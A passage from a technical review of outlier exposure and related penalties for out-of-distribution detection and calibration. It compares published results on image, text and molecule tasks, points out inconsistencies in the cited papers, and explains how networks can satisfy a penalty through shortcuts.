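Hafner and colleagues kept the noise small because they expected uncertainty near the edge of the data to spread outwards on its own. Lee's group generated outliers near the edge of the in-distribution data for the same reason.

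But in the middle of a well-covered region, a noisy input usually lands among real ones, so outliers are about as dense as ID data there and $s$ is $1/(1+\gamma)$. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the prior gets a weight of about 9% even on familiar inputs. With $\mu_y=0$, a prediction of 2 would shrink to 1.82. Hafner and colleagues instead set $\mu_y$ to the label of the original example, so the penalty widens the prediction but still trains the network to recover the right answer from a noisy input.

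Their main version separates knowledge uncertainty from data uncertainty. The last layer's weights for the mean have a probability distribution instead of fixed values, so the predicted mean has its own variance, which represents what the network doesn't know. A second output, $\sigma^2(x)$, represents noise in the labels. The penalty applies only to the distribution of the mean, so it can raise knowledge uncertainty without raising data uncertainty.

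This separation matters in active learning, where the model helps to choose which examples to label next. Labelling a noisy input teaches little, however uncertain the prediction is. Hafner and colleagues therefore chose examples with a probability proportional to

$$\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(x)]}{\sigma^2(x)}\right)^2$$

If the variance of the mean is three times the noise variance, an example is 16 times as likely to be chosen as one whose mean has zero variance.

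The first test used a noisy sine curve, with labels available in only two bands of the input. Without the penalty, an ordinary network had a root mean squared error of 1.46 and a Bayesian network 0.75. The average negative log density of the true labels, which becomes very large when a narrow predicted distribution misses the label, was about 130 million for the ordinary network and 10.3 for the Bayesian one. With the penalty, both error measures fell as the network chose more examples. The penalty also helped when networks started with 10 labelled flights and chose 10 more at a time from a set of 700,000, and it reduced the Bayesian network's error at every noise level tested.

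With labels for all 700,000 flights, the penalty no longer helped. The Bayesian network had a negative log density of 4.38 with or without it, and an error of 24.59 without it and 24.71 with it. Both versions beat the best earlier results (4.89 and 26.57), so the penalty wasn't needed for the record that the paper reports on this dataset. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty estimates aren't necessary when a large training set resembles the test set.

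The flight data have only eight input variables, and noise seems to work much less well on images. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers for OE, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of outlier no better than before. Hafner and colleagues suggest using correlated noise for images, such as mixtures of two images.

### Priors over functions at chosen points

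Most regularisation acts on a network's weights. Weight decay, for example, keeps them small, but small weights don't say much about what the network predicts on a particular unfamiliar input. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, put the prior on the outputs instead. The developer chooses a set of context points $\hat x$, which play the role of training outliers, and a distribution over the outputs that a plausible function would have there. For each output, the penalty is

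$$\frac{\tau_f}{2}\,f(\hat x)^\top K^{-1}f(\hat x),\qquad K=h(\hat x)\,h(\hat x)^\top+I$$

where $f(\hat x)$ lists the outputs for a batch of context points, $\tau_f$ is the strength of the penalty and $h(\hat x)$ contains the features that a fixed network computes for them. That network can be pretrained or randomly initialised. A second term keeps the weights small in the usual way.

The penalty is lowest when every output is zero. In a classifier, zero logits give a uniform prediction, which represents uncertainty. In a regression model whose labels have been rescaled to average zero, an output of zero is the mean of the labels, but this doesn't represent uncertainty unless the model also predicts a wide variance.

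The matrix $K$ makes the penalty depend on how similar the context points are. Take two points whose feature vectors have length one, and ignore the factor $\tau_f/2$. If the features are identical, the penalty is 0.67 when the outputs are 1 and 1, but 2 when they are 1 and −1. If the features are unrelated, the penalty is 1 in both cases. The penalty therefore discourages both large outputs and abrupt changes between similar inputs. OE's penalty doesn't discourage such changes because it treats each outlier separately.

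Rudner and colleagues tested only image classification. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 images as context points, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 93.0% to 99.4%. For a classifier of clothing images with old Japanese characters as context points, the AUROC rose from 94.9% to 99.9%. The second result is harder to interpret because the paper lists the test set as handwritten digits in its table, but as the same Japanese characters used as context points in its text.

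### Designing molecules with a cautious guide

*Context-Guided Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Molecular and Protein Design* (Klarner, Rudner et al., 2024) extended this penalty to regression. The paper uses diffusion models to generate molecules. At each step, a separate guidance model predicts how desirable the unfinished molecule is, and the gradient of that prediction steers the next step. If the guidance model is overconfident about unfamiliar molecules, it can steer the diffusion model towards compounds that it wrongly predicts are desirable.

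The guidance model has one output for the mean and another for the variance, and the penalty applies to both:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2}\big(f^j(\hat x)-m^j\big)^\top K^{-1}\big(f^j(\hat x)-m^j\big),\qquad K=\sigma_t\,h(\hat x)\,h(\hat x)^\top+\tau_t I$$

The target $m^1$ is the mean of the training labels, and the developer chooses a high variance for the target $m^2$. In a two-dimensional example with labels rescaled to a variance of one, the target mean was −0.38 and the target variance about 2. The settings $\sigma_t$ and $\tau_t$ change with the amount of noise left in the molecule. Klarner and colleagues say they raise $\tau_t$ at high noise levels to penalise overconfidence more, but in the printed formula a larger $\tau_t$ weakens the penalty.

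For drug-like molecules, they took 250,000 compounds from ZINC, a database of purchasable chemicals, and scored each one by its estimated binding to a protein, ease of synthesis and similarity to known drugs. They trained the guidance model on the lower-scoring half and used another 500,000 unlabeled compounds as the context set. They then generated 3,000 molecules per model, discarded those that closely resembled a training molecule or failed the synthesis and drug-likeness thresholds, and compared the best 5% of the remaining binding scores.

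They report better molecules for all five target proteins than with weight decay, an ensemble, or a guidance model pretrained on the same unlabelled compounds. The ensemble and the pretrained model did better on familiar molecules. The team chose the settings for all the methods using the higher-scoring half of the labelled data, which gave them all some help with unfamiliar molecules. A developer looking for molecules better than any known one wouldn't have such a set, although holding out the best known compounds would be a reasonable substitute.

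The choice of context points mattered more than their number. With a random 1% of the context set, performance fell to the level of weight decay, and a random 10% did clearly worse than the full set. But the 10% most similar to the training data matched the full set. Context points near the edge of the training data seem to provide most of the benefit here, as Hafner and colleagues expected. The number of context points in each training step had little effect until it became very small. The scores for three of the proteins were 0.66, 0.48 and 0.57 with either 32 or 128 points per step, and 0.62, 0.45 and 0.53 with eight.

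A second experiment was a search for flat, ring-shaped molecules with useful electronic properties, where a lower score is better. The average score was 0.45 with the guidance strength at zero and 0.34 at the highest strength in the comparison. Removing the most relevant molecules from the context set made the results worse. In a third experiment, on antibody sequences, the penalty helped mainly once the generated sequences moved away from the training data.

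These gains must come mostly from a predicted mean that returns to the average and changes smoothly, because the predicted variance has no direct effect on the generator. For a continuous property, Klarner and colleagues define the probability of success as $\exp(\mu(x)-C)$, where $\mu(x)$ is the predicted mean and $C$ is a goal value, so the gradient of its logarithm is just the gradient of $\mu(x)$. The variance target can contribute at most through the features that the two outputs share.

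### Networks that drift towards a constant without a penalty

Some networks move towards a cautious prediction even without training on outliers. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) compared networks' outputs with the best constant prediction, which is the single output that minimises the training loss if the network ignores its input. With cross-entropy, this is the class prior. With the Gaussian log loss, it is the mean and variance of the training labels, which a developer might also choose as the target for a penalty.

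The experiments used eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, and tested networks on altered or naturally different data. A small model was trained to tell each test set apart from the training data, as a measure of how unfamiliar the test set was. The more easily it separated the two, the closer the main networks' predictions came to the constant prediction with the lowest average loss on the training data. The pattern appeared with cross-entropy, squared error and the Gaussian log loss, and in convolutional networks and transformers.

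One possible explanation is that unfamiliar inputs simply produce smaller outputs, which would make a classifier less confident. But the Gaussian networks predicted a *larger* variance on unfamiliar inputs, so shrinking outputs can't be the whole explanation. Kang and colleagues looked inside networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10 and found two effects that together could produce the drift:

- The features of unfamiliar inputs matched the directions that the later layers' weights respond to less well, so the signal from the input shrank from layer to layer.
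- With little signal left, the constant terms (biases) in the layers determined most of the output. When Kang and colleagues set the signal to zero at a late layer, the output was close to the best constant.

The first effect agrees with the shorter feature vectors that Dhamija's group measured on unknown inputs.

The drift is compatible with the proof by Hein's group that common networks become confident far from the training data, because that proof concerns inputs that move away without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, and the theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues also assumes bounded inputs. Kang and colleagues found that the drift does not hold for adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to mislead a network, and they say they can't yet characterise when it occurs or how far it goes.

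The drift towards the best constant prediction can be far from complete. On photographs, the digit classifiers of Hein's group and of Hendrycks and Gimpel had an average confidence far above the 10% that this constant would give. The drift is also weakest on inputs that differ little from the training data (near-OOD inputs), so a penalty has the most room to help there. On very different inputs, a penalty may mostly strengthen the drift that already occurs. A fair test therefore has to compare it with an ordinary network rather than assume that ordinary networks are always overconfident.

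Drifting all the way to the best constant prediction helps only if that constant is cautious. If 99% of the training examples belong to one class, the constant prediction gives that class a probability of 99%. Kang and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the loss so that the best constant leads to the action the user wants. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible decision. The reward was 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ on average. A network that drifts to the best constant will therefore predict −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it will abstain. This method doesn't require training on outliers, and Kang and colleagues report that it worked surprisingly well.

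### Uniform predictions for every token

At each position in a text, a language model acts as a classifier that uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a character. Hendrycks and colleagues applied OE to language models by adding the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the model's prediction to the training loss at each token of the outlier text.

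They trained word-level and character-level recurrent networks on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, then fine-tuned both with Wikipedia articles as outliers. The OOD score was the average number of bits the model needed per word or character, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. The test passages were 70 words or 150 characters long and came from five kinds of web text. The table shows FPR90, the percentage of newspaper passages wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 90% of the web passages.

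| Web text | Words, before | Words, with OE | Characters, before | Characters, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 41.4 | 3.65 | 96.9 | 49.9 |
| Emails | 64.9 | 0.17 | 99.5 | 90.6 |
| Newsgroups | 54.9 | 0.17 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Product reviews | 30.5 | 0.85 | 99.0 | 74.6 |
| Weblogs | 50.8 | 0.08 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mean, as published | 48.5 | 0.98 | 99.0 | 89.4 |

The published mean in the last column doesn't match the five values above it, which average 82.9%. By either figure, the word model became an almost perfect detector and the character model remained a poor one at this threshold, although its AUROC rose from 77.5% to 86.3%. One likely reason is that a uniform prediction has a much higher loss over words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words the loss is 13.3 bits per word, far above that of a good model, whereas with 50 characters it is only 5.6 bits per character.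 Spelling is also similar in newspapers and on the web, so a character model has fewer differences to detect.

This penalty is suited to detecting unfamiliar text but not to generating text, because a model that samples from uniform predictions over words produces a random string of words. The models were also small recurrent networks trained on one newspaper corpus. A general-purpose assistant has to handle Wikipedia articles, emails and weblogs, so none of these texts could serve as its outliers.

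### Unfamiliar questions

When a language model can't answer a question reliably, the useful reply is usually something like "I don't know." A model can assign nearly 100% probability to every token of that reply, and it can have high entropy over tokens even when it would almost always give the same answer, if there are many ways to phrase it. The target for an unfamiliar question therefore has to be a whole response, which works more like the extra "none of these" class than like OE's uniform target.

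Fine-tuning could set this response by teaching the model the best constant prediction for unfamiliar questions. If the fine-tuning data include questions about people the model has never encountered, it can infer little about the answers from the questions, so the loss is lowest when it predicts the general distribution of answers to such questions. The model should therefore learn to name a plausible birthplace for anyone it doesn't recognize if the examples all give specific birthplaces, or to say "I don't know" if that is the answer in every example.

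This works only as far as the model can distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones. If it can't, and the answer is "I don't know" in 30% of the examples, the ideal model gives that reply a probability of 30% on every question, including those it could have answered. This is the same problem as contamination among training outliers.

Reinforcement learning often adds another KL penalty to a language model's training, and it has a different purpose. The model $\pi$ learns to earn a reward $r$ while staying close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the version from before this stage of training:

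$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]\Big]$$

The KL penalty pulls the model towards the reference model's answers on every prompt $x$, familiar or not. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. Suppose the reference model gives 90% to a wrong answer and 10% to "I don't know". If both replies earn the same reward, the probabilities stay at 90% and 10%, so the penalty preserves the overconfidence. If "I don't know" earns one point more and $\beta$ is 0.5, the reward makes the model more cautious, but the penalty limits the probability of "I don't know" to 45%.

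## How much do the penalties improve detection, and what do they cost?

In the 2018 paper that introduced it, outlier exposure improved average detection on every image and text task tested. Later tests found similar gains on small images, but smaller gains and sometimes losses on larger, more varied photographs.

### The 2018 results

Hendrycks and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on each dataset, fine-tuned a copy of it with OE, and used MSP as the detection score for both. They tested each image classifier on eight or nine kinds of outlier and averaged the results over ten runs. They chose the penalty weight using random noise and altered ID images, so the test outliers didn't influence the settings. The table shows the mean AUROC over all test sets, then the AUROC on the test set that most resembles the ID data.

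| ID data | Ordinary, mean | OE, mean | Closest test set | Ordinary | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0 | 100.0 | Photographed letters | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | Other ImageNet classes | 72.8 | 97.9 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 66.5 | 90.6 | Other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 |

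Detection improved less than average when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar ones. OE hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images, or a scene classifier detect new kinds of scene. It did help a TinyImageNet classifier detect similar images, perhaps partly because the training outliers and the closest test images both came from ImageNet.

Computer-generated test images also raise the means. Three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-100 are random noise or artificial blobs, and on these OE raised the mean AUROC from 73.1% to 95.3%. On the other five, which contain real photographs, it rose from 73.1% to 83.5%, a gain that is still substantial but less than half as large.

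The text classifiers improved at least as much. Mean AUROC over ten collections of unfamiliar text rose from 82.7% to 97.7% for a classifier of newsgroup posts, from 82.1% to 99.3% for one of question types, and from 61.6% to 89.3% for one of film reviews.

OE also helped a model that doesn't classify images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable an image is, on CIFAR-10. It assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC on house numbers was only 15.8%. Fine-tuning with a penalty that made outliers less probable than ID images raised that AUROC to 75.8% and the mean over eight test sets from 65.8% to 83.7%.

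### Results on a newer benchmark

Wan and colleagues ran OE and many other methods on OpenOOD v1.5, which separates near-OOD from far-OOD inputs. AOE, a version of OE with softened targets, is their own method, so they had more reason to tune it than the methods they compared it with.

One of those methods, LogitNorm, uses no outliers. It rescales the logits to a fixed length during training, so the network can't reduce its loss by making them larger. The table shows AUROC on the three ID datasets. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet.

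| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (MSP) | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 96.7 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 93.3 |
| OE | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 84.5 | 88.2 |
| MixOE | 88.7 | 91.9 | 81.0 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 88.4 |
| DAL | 94.4 | 91.9 | 86.0 | 82.4 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
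| AOE | 95.6 | 97.0 | 88.3 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 89.2 |

OE's biggest advantage is on near-OOD inputs for the two CIFAR datasets, where it beats the ordinary classifier by about seven and eight points. These gains are averages over two test sets, on which OE's results differ widely. One is TinyImageNet, and the training outliers came from other classes of the same collection. OE had an AUROC of 99.1% on TinyImageNet with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, and 99.9% with CIFAR-100. On the other test set, the CIFAR dataset the classifier wasn't trained on, it had 90.5% and 76.7%, respectively.

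At the threshold that keeps 95% of CIFAR-100 images, OE wrongly accepted 0.2% of the TinyImageNet images but 61.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. The training outliers share no classes with the test set, so the network isn't just recognizing objects it has already seen. It may be recognizing how the collection's images were cropped and resized. VOS, which generates outliers in feature space and needs no outside images, did slightly better than OE on the CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 79.1%.

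For ImageNet-200, the training outliers came from the other 800 classes of the 1,000-class ImageNet. OE improved near-OOD detection by only 1.2 points and made far-OOD detection 1.9 points worse. All the outlier-based methods in the comparison had a lower far-OOD AUROC than the ordinary classifier, while LogitNorm's was 3.2 points higher than the classifier's. LogitNorm did worse than the ordinary classifier on near-OOD inputs, so neither approach is better for every kind of outlier.

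The drop in far-OOD AUROC wouldn't affect every user. At the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, the ordinary classifier wrongly accepted 35.4% of far-OOD images and OE accepted 35.2%, so OE's lower AUROC must come from other thresholds.

Small differences between OE variants call for caution because the choice of network or score can affect results as much. On CIFAR-100, replacing ResNet-18 with the wider WideResNet raised OE's far-OOD AUROC from 81.4% to 88.9%, a larger gain than AOE's. Keeping ResNet-18 but using the energy score instead of MSP raised it to 84.1%. The paper also gives MixOE's near-OOD FPR95 on ImageNet-200 as 86.8% in one table and 58.0% in another. The 86.8% is probably a misprint, because the average printed beside it matches the 58.0% figure.

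### Why the gains shrink at larger scale

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found a similar decline. They first trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on six other image datasets. With MSP as the score, OE had a mean AUROC of 98.6%, compared with 93.4% for ordinary training. OE also had a higher mean AUROC, 93.2% compared with 88.9%, in open-set recognition, where the unfamiliar images belong to classes held out from the same or a similar dataset.

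They then trained larger networks on ImageNet and on three collections with closely related classes: birds, cars and aircraft. Some test images belonged to new classes. Others showed familiar ImageNet classes, but were corrupted by effects such as blur, noise or weather, or drawn in various artistic styles. For OE, they used either scene photographs from Places or web photographs from YFCC15M, a much larger collection.

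The table shows AUROC with the largest logit as the score. The figures for new classes are averages over an easy and a hard test set.

| Test images | Ordinary | OE with Places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes | 77.7 | 79.0 | 76.0 |
| New birds | 83.8 | 76.5 | 72.7 |
| New cars | 88.1 | 84.9 | 77.7 |
| New aircraft | 86.6 | 83.8 | 70.4 |
| Corrupted ImageNet images | 67.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
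| Artistic versions of ImageNet classes | 86.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 |

Outlier exposure (OE) beat ordinary training only on new ImageNet classes, and only when the outliers came from Places. The paper's printed averages for OE are lower than its individual results imply. With outliers from YFCC15M, the printed overall average is 71.5%, but the individual results average about 74.0%. Ordinary training averages 82.7%, so it beats OE on either figure.

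Wang, Vaze and Han attribute OE's success on small benchmarks to training outliers that resemble the test outliers. They tested this by measuring the distance between the two sets in a network's feature space in two ways. One averaged the distance from each test outlier to its nearest training outliers, and the other compared the two distributions as a whole. Detection got worse as either distance grew.

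They also looked up the nearest neighbours of individual images among the ID data and the training outliers combined. For textures and scenes shown to a CIFAR-10 network, the neighbours came from the training outliers. For altered ImageNet images, the neighbours didn't consistently come from the outliers.

These correlations don't prove that distance causes the decline, since the datasets also differ in other ways. A more direct test kept the task the same and changed only the outliers. OE did worse when YFCC15M replaced the 300,000 web images used for CIFAR-10. YFCC15M also did worse than Places on all the new-class tests, so a larger collection alone doesn't solve the problem.

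Contamination may have contributed too. Random web photographs rarely show one of ten particular classes, but they probably often show one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of distance.

### A test on plant diseases

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* tested the methods on a narrower practical problem, identifying four diseases and healthy leaves in photographs of apple trees. The classifier had 8,527 training images, and most of the methods used 1,600 photographs of unrelated objects as outliers. The first three columns show AUROC, and the last shows balanced accuracy, the average of the five classes' accuracies.

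| Method | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (MSP) | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 | 93.4 |
| OE | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 | 93.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| WOODS | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 | 91.6 |

OE greatly improved detection without reducing accuracy, but energy fine-tuning was better on all three test sets. The difference was largest on flowers, where FPR95 was 84.7% for OE and 21.2% for energy fine-tuning. For most of the methods, cars were about as hard to detect as flowers, although a person would consider flowers much more similar to leaves than cars are.

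It is unclear whether the ordinary classifier's result on flowers was 41.5% or 58%. The paper's text gives 58%, which is about what 41.5% would become if the sign of the detection score were reversed. OE therefore improved the result by either 41 or about 25 points.

On flowers, a simpler method did almost as well as OE without using any training outliers. It measured the distance from each image to its five nearest training images in the ordinary classifier's feature space, and it had an AUROC of 81%. After energy fine-tuning, the same measure had an AUROC of 98%. The ordinary network's features already separated most flowers from leaves, but its class probabilities didn't reflect that separation.

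This was a small study by one researcher, who tried only a few settings for each method. It shows that a penalty can help on a specialised task with few outliers, but it can't establish which method is generally best.

### Effects on accuracy

OE usually has little effect on classification accuracy. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, it reduced accuracy by 0.4 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by 0.6 points on ImageNet-200. Some variants reduced accuracy more. DAL, which searches for worst-case outliers, reduced it by 2.1 points on CIFAR-10. DOE, which transforms outliers to make them harder, reduced it by 6.5 points on ImageNet-200, though its results varied a lot between runs.

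How OE is trained also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues compared three versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged.

| Training | Classification error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.16% | 34.9% |
| Ordinary, then fine-tuned with OE | 5.27% | 9.5% |
| OE from the start | 4.26% | 6.2% |

Training with Outlier Exposure (OE) from the start gave the best accuracy and detection, but it doesn't seem to work on every dataset. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* reports that this training didn't converge stably on a set of about 10,000 plant images. Fine-tuning a finished classifier with OE at a lower learning rate did work.

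### Calibration when some inputs are outliers

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration on an equal mix of ID and OOD inputs, and counted every prediction on an OOD input as wrong.

They grouped predictions by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and calculated the root mean square of these differences. Before the test, they adjusted both the ordinary and the fine-tuned classifier with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number. They chose the number that gave the best probabilities on held-out training examples.

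The rescaled version in the table also converts each confidence $c$ to

$$c'=\frac{c-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

so that a uniform prediction, which has a top probability of $1/K$, becomes a confidence of zero.

| ID data | Ordinary | OE | OE, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 22.3 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| TinyImageNet | 12.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

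OE reduced the calibration error by about 40% to 80%. Rescaling reduced it further with ten classes but made almost no difference with 100 or 200, because $1/K$ is already close to zero with that many classes.

The formula for the ideal OE prediction explains why rescaling helps. If an ID input clearly belongs to one class, the ideal confidence is $s(x)+(1-s(x))/K$, which rescaling turns into $s(x)$. If ID inputs and outliers arrive in the proportion implied by the penalty weight, $s(x)$ is the probability that the input is ID, and therefore that the prediction is right.

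The benefit depends on how common outliers are. If they make up 1% of inputs instead of half, they contribute much less to an ordinary classifier's error, and OE has less to correct. OE could also make calibration worse on ID inputs that resemble the outliers. In an earlier example, the ideal model assigned 83% confidence to an input that an ordinary classifier would correctly assign 95%. Temperature scaling can correct the average confidence but not a shortfall that affects only some inputs. The 2018 test used only the mixture, so it doesn't show how large this effect is.

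### Valid inputs in an unfamiliar form

A high AUROC on blurred images isn't necessarily desirable. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and whether a detector should flag it depends on whether the classifier can still recognize the dog.

In the large-scale tests by Wang, Vaze and Han, networks trained with OE had a lower AUROC for separating corrupted images from clean ones than networks trained the ordinary way. OE therefore doesn't seem to have lowered confidence on corrupted images in particular. It could still have lowered confidence on clean and corrupted images alike, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

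They also proposed a measure called outlier-aware accuracy, which rewards a network for keeping altered images that it can still classify correctly. An accepted image counts as a success if the network classifies it correctly, and a flagged image counts as a success if it was altered and the network would have misclassified it.

Suppose there are 100 clean photographs and 100 blurred ones, and the network correctly classifies 80 of the clean ones and 50 of the blurred ones. The outcome depends on which images the detector flags:

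| Flagged images | Successes among accepted images | Successes among flagged images | Outlier-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 0 | 65% |
| All 100 blurred images | 80 | 50 | 65% |
| Only the 50 misclassified blurred images | 130 | 50 | 90% |

In this example, a perfect blur detector is no better than no detector, because it rejects 50 correct predictions. With maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score, outlier-aware accuracy averaged over many thresholds was 66.1% for ordinary networks and 62.3% for networks trained with Outlier Exposure (OE) using YFCC15M as the outlier data. The measure combines classification and detection, so the difference could come from either.

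The problem is clearer with text. In the 2018 experiments, outlier exposure made the film-review classifier better at distinguishing reviews in its own dataset from those in another film-review dataset, raising AUROC from 54.3% to 85.9%. This counts as a success on the benchmark, even though the reviews in the other dataset also have correct labels.

SCONE, a 2023 extension of WOODS, adds altered ID inputs to the unlabelled data and uses an energy margin to try to keep the detector from rejecting them. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* didn't evaluate SCONE because the classifier's training already included blurred, rotated and recoloured leaves, and stronger changes made the plants unrecognisable. Training on labelled, altered images also partly prevents these rejections, because it makes similar images part of the ID data.

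### The penalty weight, data and computation

A badly chosen penalty weight can ruin the classifier. In the plant-disease experiments, a large weight combined with a high learning rate made OE's predictions nearly uniform on ID images as well as on outliers. The learning rate mattered more than any other setting for the stability of OE, energy fine-tuning and WOODS.

A simple calculation suggests how this can happen. Take a classifier with five classes and an average task loss of 0.2 that gives outliers a top probability of 99%, with the rest spread evenly. Its cross-entropy to uniform on the outliers is 4.80. If it made every prediction uniform, both losses would become $\log 5$, or 1.61. The task loss would rise by 1.41 and the outlier loss would fall by 3.19, so the total would fall for any penalty weight above

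$$\frac{1.41}{3.19}\approx 0.44$$

Early in fine-tuning, a network can reduce the loss by flattening all its predictions. Learning to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs would reduce the loss further, but large update steps may flatten every prediction before the network learns the distinction.

WOODS was harder to stabilise because its training also adjusts the weights that enforce its two constraints. In one run, a weight grew past 20 and validation accuracy collapsed. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* fixed this by capping the weights, slowing their updates and letting the detector flag 10% of in-distribution examples instead of 5%.

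In other experiments, results were less sensitive to the penalty's weight. Wan and colleagues got comparable results for AOE with fixed weights of 0.5 and 1.0 and with three schedules that increased the weight during training. Hendrycks and colleagues used a single weight for all their image classifiers, chosen so that accuracy would hardly change.

Fine-tuning an existing classifier with outlier exposure takes a modest amount of extra computation. For CIFAR, Hendrycks and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the in-distribution data, then fine-tuned for ten more, using about 1% of the 80 Million Tiny Images collection as outliers. Training with outlier exposure from the start takes longer and sometimes needs more memory, since the network processes outliers throughout. The finished classifier takes no more computation to run than an ordinary one.

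Suitable outliers may be harder to obtain than the computation. In the ImageNet-200 experiments, the outliers came from four times as many classes as the task, with images photographed and collected in a similar way. Even so, OE improved near-OOD detection by only 1.2 points.

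## How can a model meet the penalty and stay confident on unfamiliar inputs?

The penalty is at its minimum when a network predicts the target on every training outlier. It doesn't depend on how the network recognizes those outliers or on what the network predicts for other unfamiliar inputs. The penalty can therefore be close to its minimum during training even if the model is confident on most unfamiliar inputs.

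### Shortcuts

Hein and colleagues saw this problem with a CIFAR-10 classifier whose only training outliers were noise images of the kind they had used for their digit classifier. The table gives the classifier's mean top probability on new noise images and on four collections of real photographs.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained with noise outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
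| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet, without similar classes | 75.7% | 74.9% |

The network met the penalty by learning to recognize noise. Its predictions on new noise images were almost perfectly uniform, so the penalty was about as low as it could go. But confidence fell by less than one point on three of the four photograph collections, and the AUROC on CIFAR-100 dropped from 85.6% to 85.0%.

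Noise-distorted photographs failed as OE outliers for the same reason. Hendrycks and colleagues write that easy cues in text can also let the objective be "optimized in unintended ways".

Image resolution could be such a cue. Suppose the familiar images are 32 pixels wide, and a developer makes outliers by enlarging 16-pixel-wide pictures, turning each pixel into a two-by-two block. Let $r(x)$ be the average difference in brightness between the first and second pixels in each row, the third and fourth, and so on. The two pixels in each pair are identical in every outlier, so $r=0$. Suppose $r$ is at least 0.05 in every familiar image.

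Most image networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$. If an ordinary classifier has features $u_j$ between 0 and $M$, a few extra units can change them to

$$h_j(x)=\max\Big(0,\;u_j(x)-M\max\big(0,\,1-r(x)/0.05\big)\Big)$$

For familiar images, the inner maximum is zero, so the features and the task loss don't change. For outliers, it is one, so every feature becomes zero. If the last layer has no bias terms, all the logits are also zero and the prediction is uniform.

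Suppose the original classifier has ten classes and gives any clear object a top logit of 6, with the others at zero. The cross-entropy to uniform on the outliers falls from 5.42 to 2.30, the lowest possible value. The new network's top probabilities are:

| Input | $r$ | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar object, sharp image | 0.08 | 97.8% |
| Training outlier, enlarged image | 0 | 10% |
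| Unfamiliar object, sharp image | 0.08 | 97.8% |
| Familiar object, enlarged image | 0 | 10% |

The network ignores what an image shows. Its AUROC on new outliers from the same source would be 100%, because the developer enlarged those images too. A network that recognized unfamiliar objects would have the same training loss, so the loss doesn't favor it over the shortcut, which is much simpler to learn. A similar shortcut may also explain OE's near-perfect detection of TinyImageNet.

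The best remedy is to process both datasets the same way. For their character-level language model, Hendrycks and colleagues converted the Wikipedia outliers to lower case and deleted every character that never occurs in the newspaper text. Otherwise, one unusual symbol could have identified a passage as an outlier. They also cleared the model's memory between passages, because information carried over from earlier passages could have revealed the source.

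Matching the processing removes only the cues the developer thinks of. Varied outliers also help, since a single shortcut is less likely to work for all of them.

### Confidence far from the data

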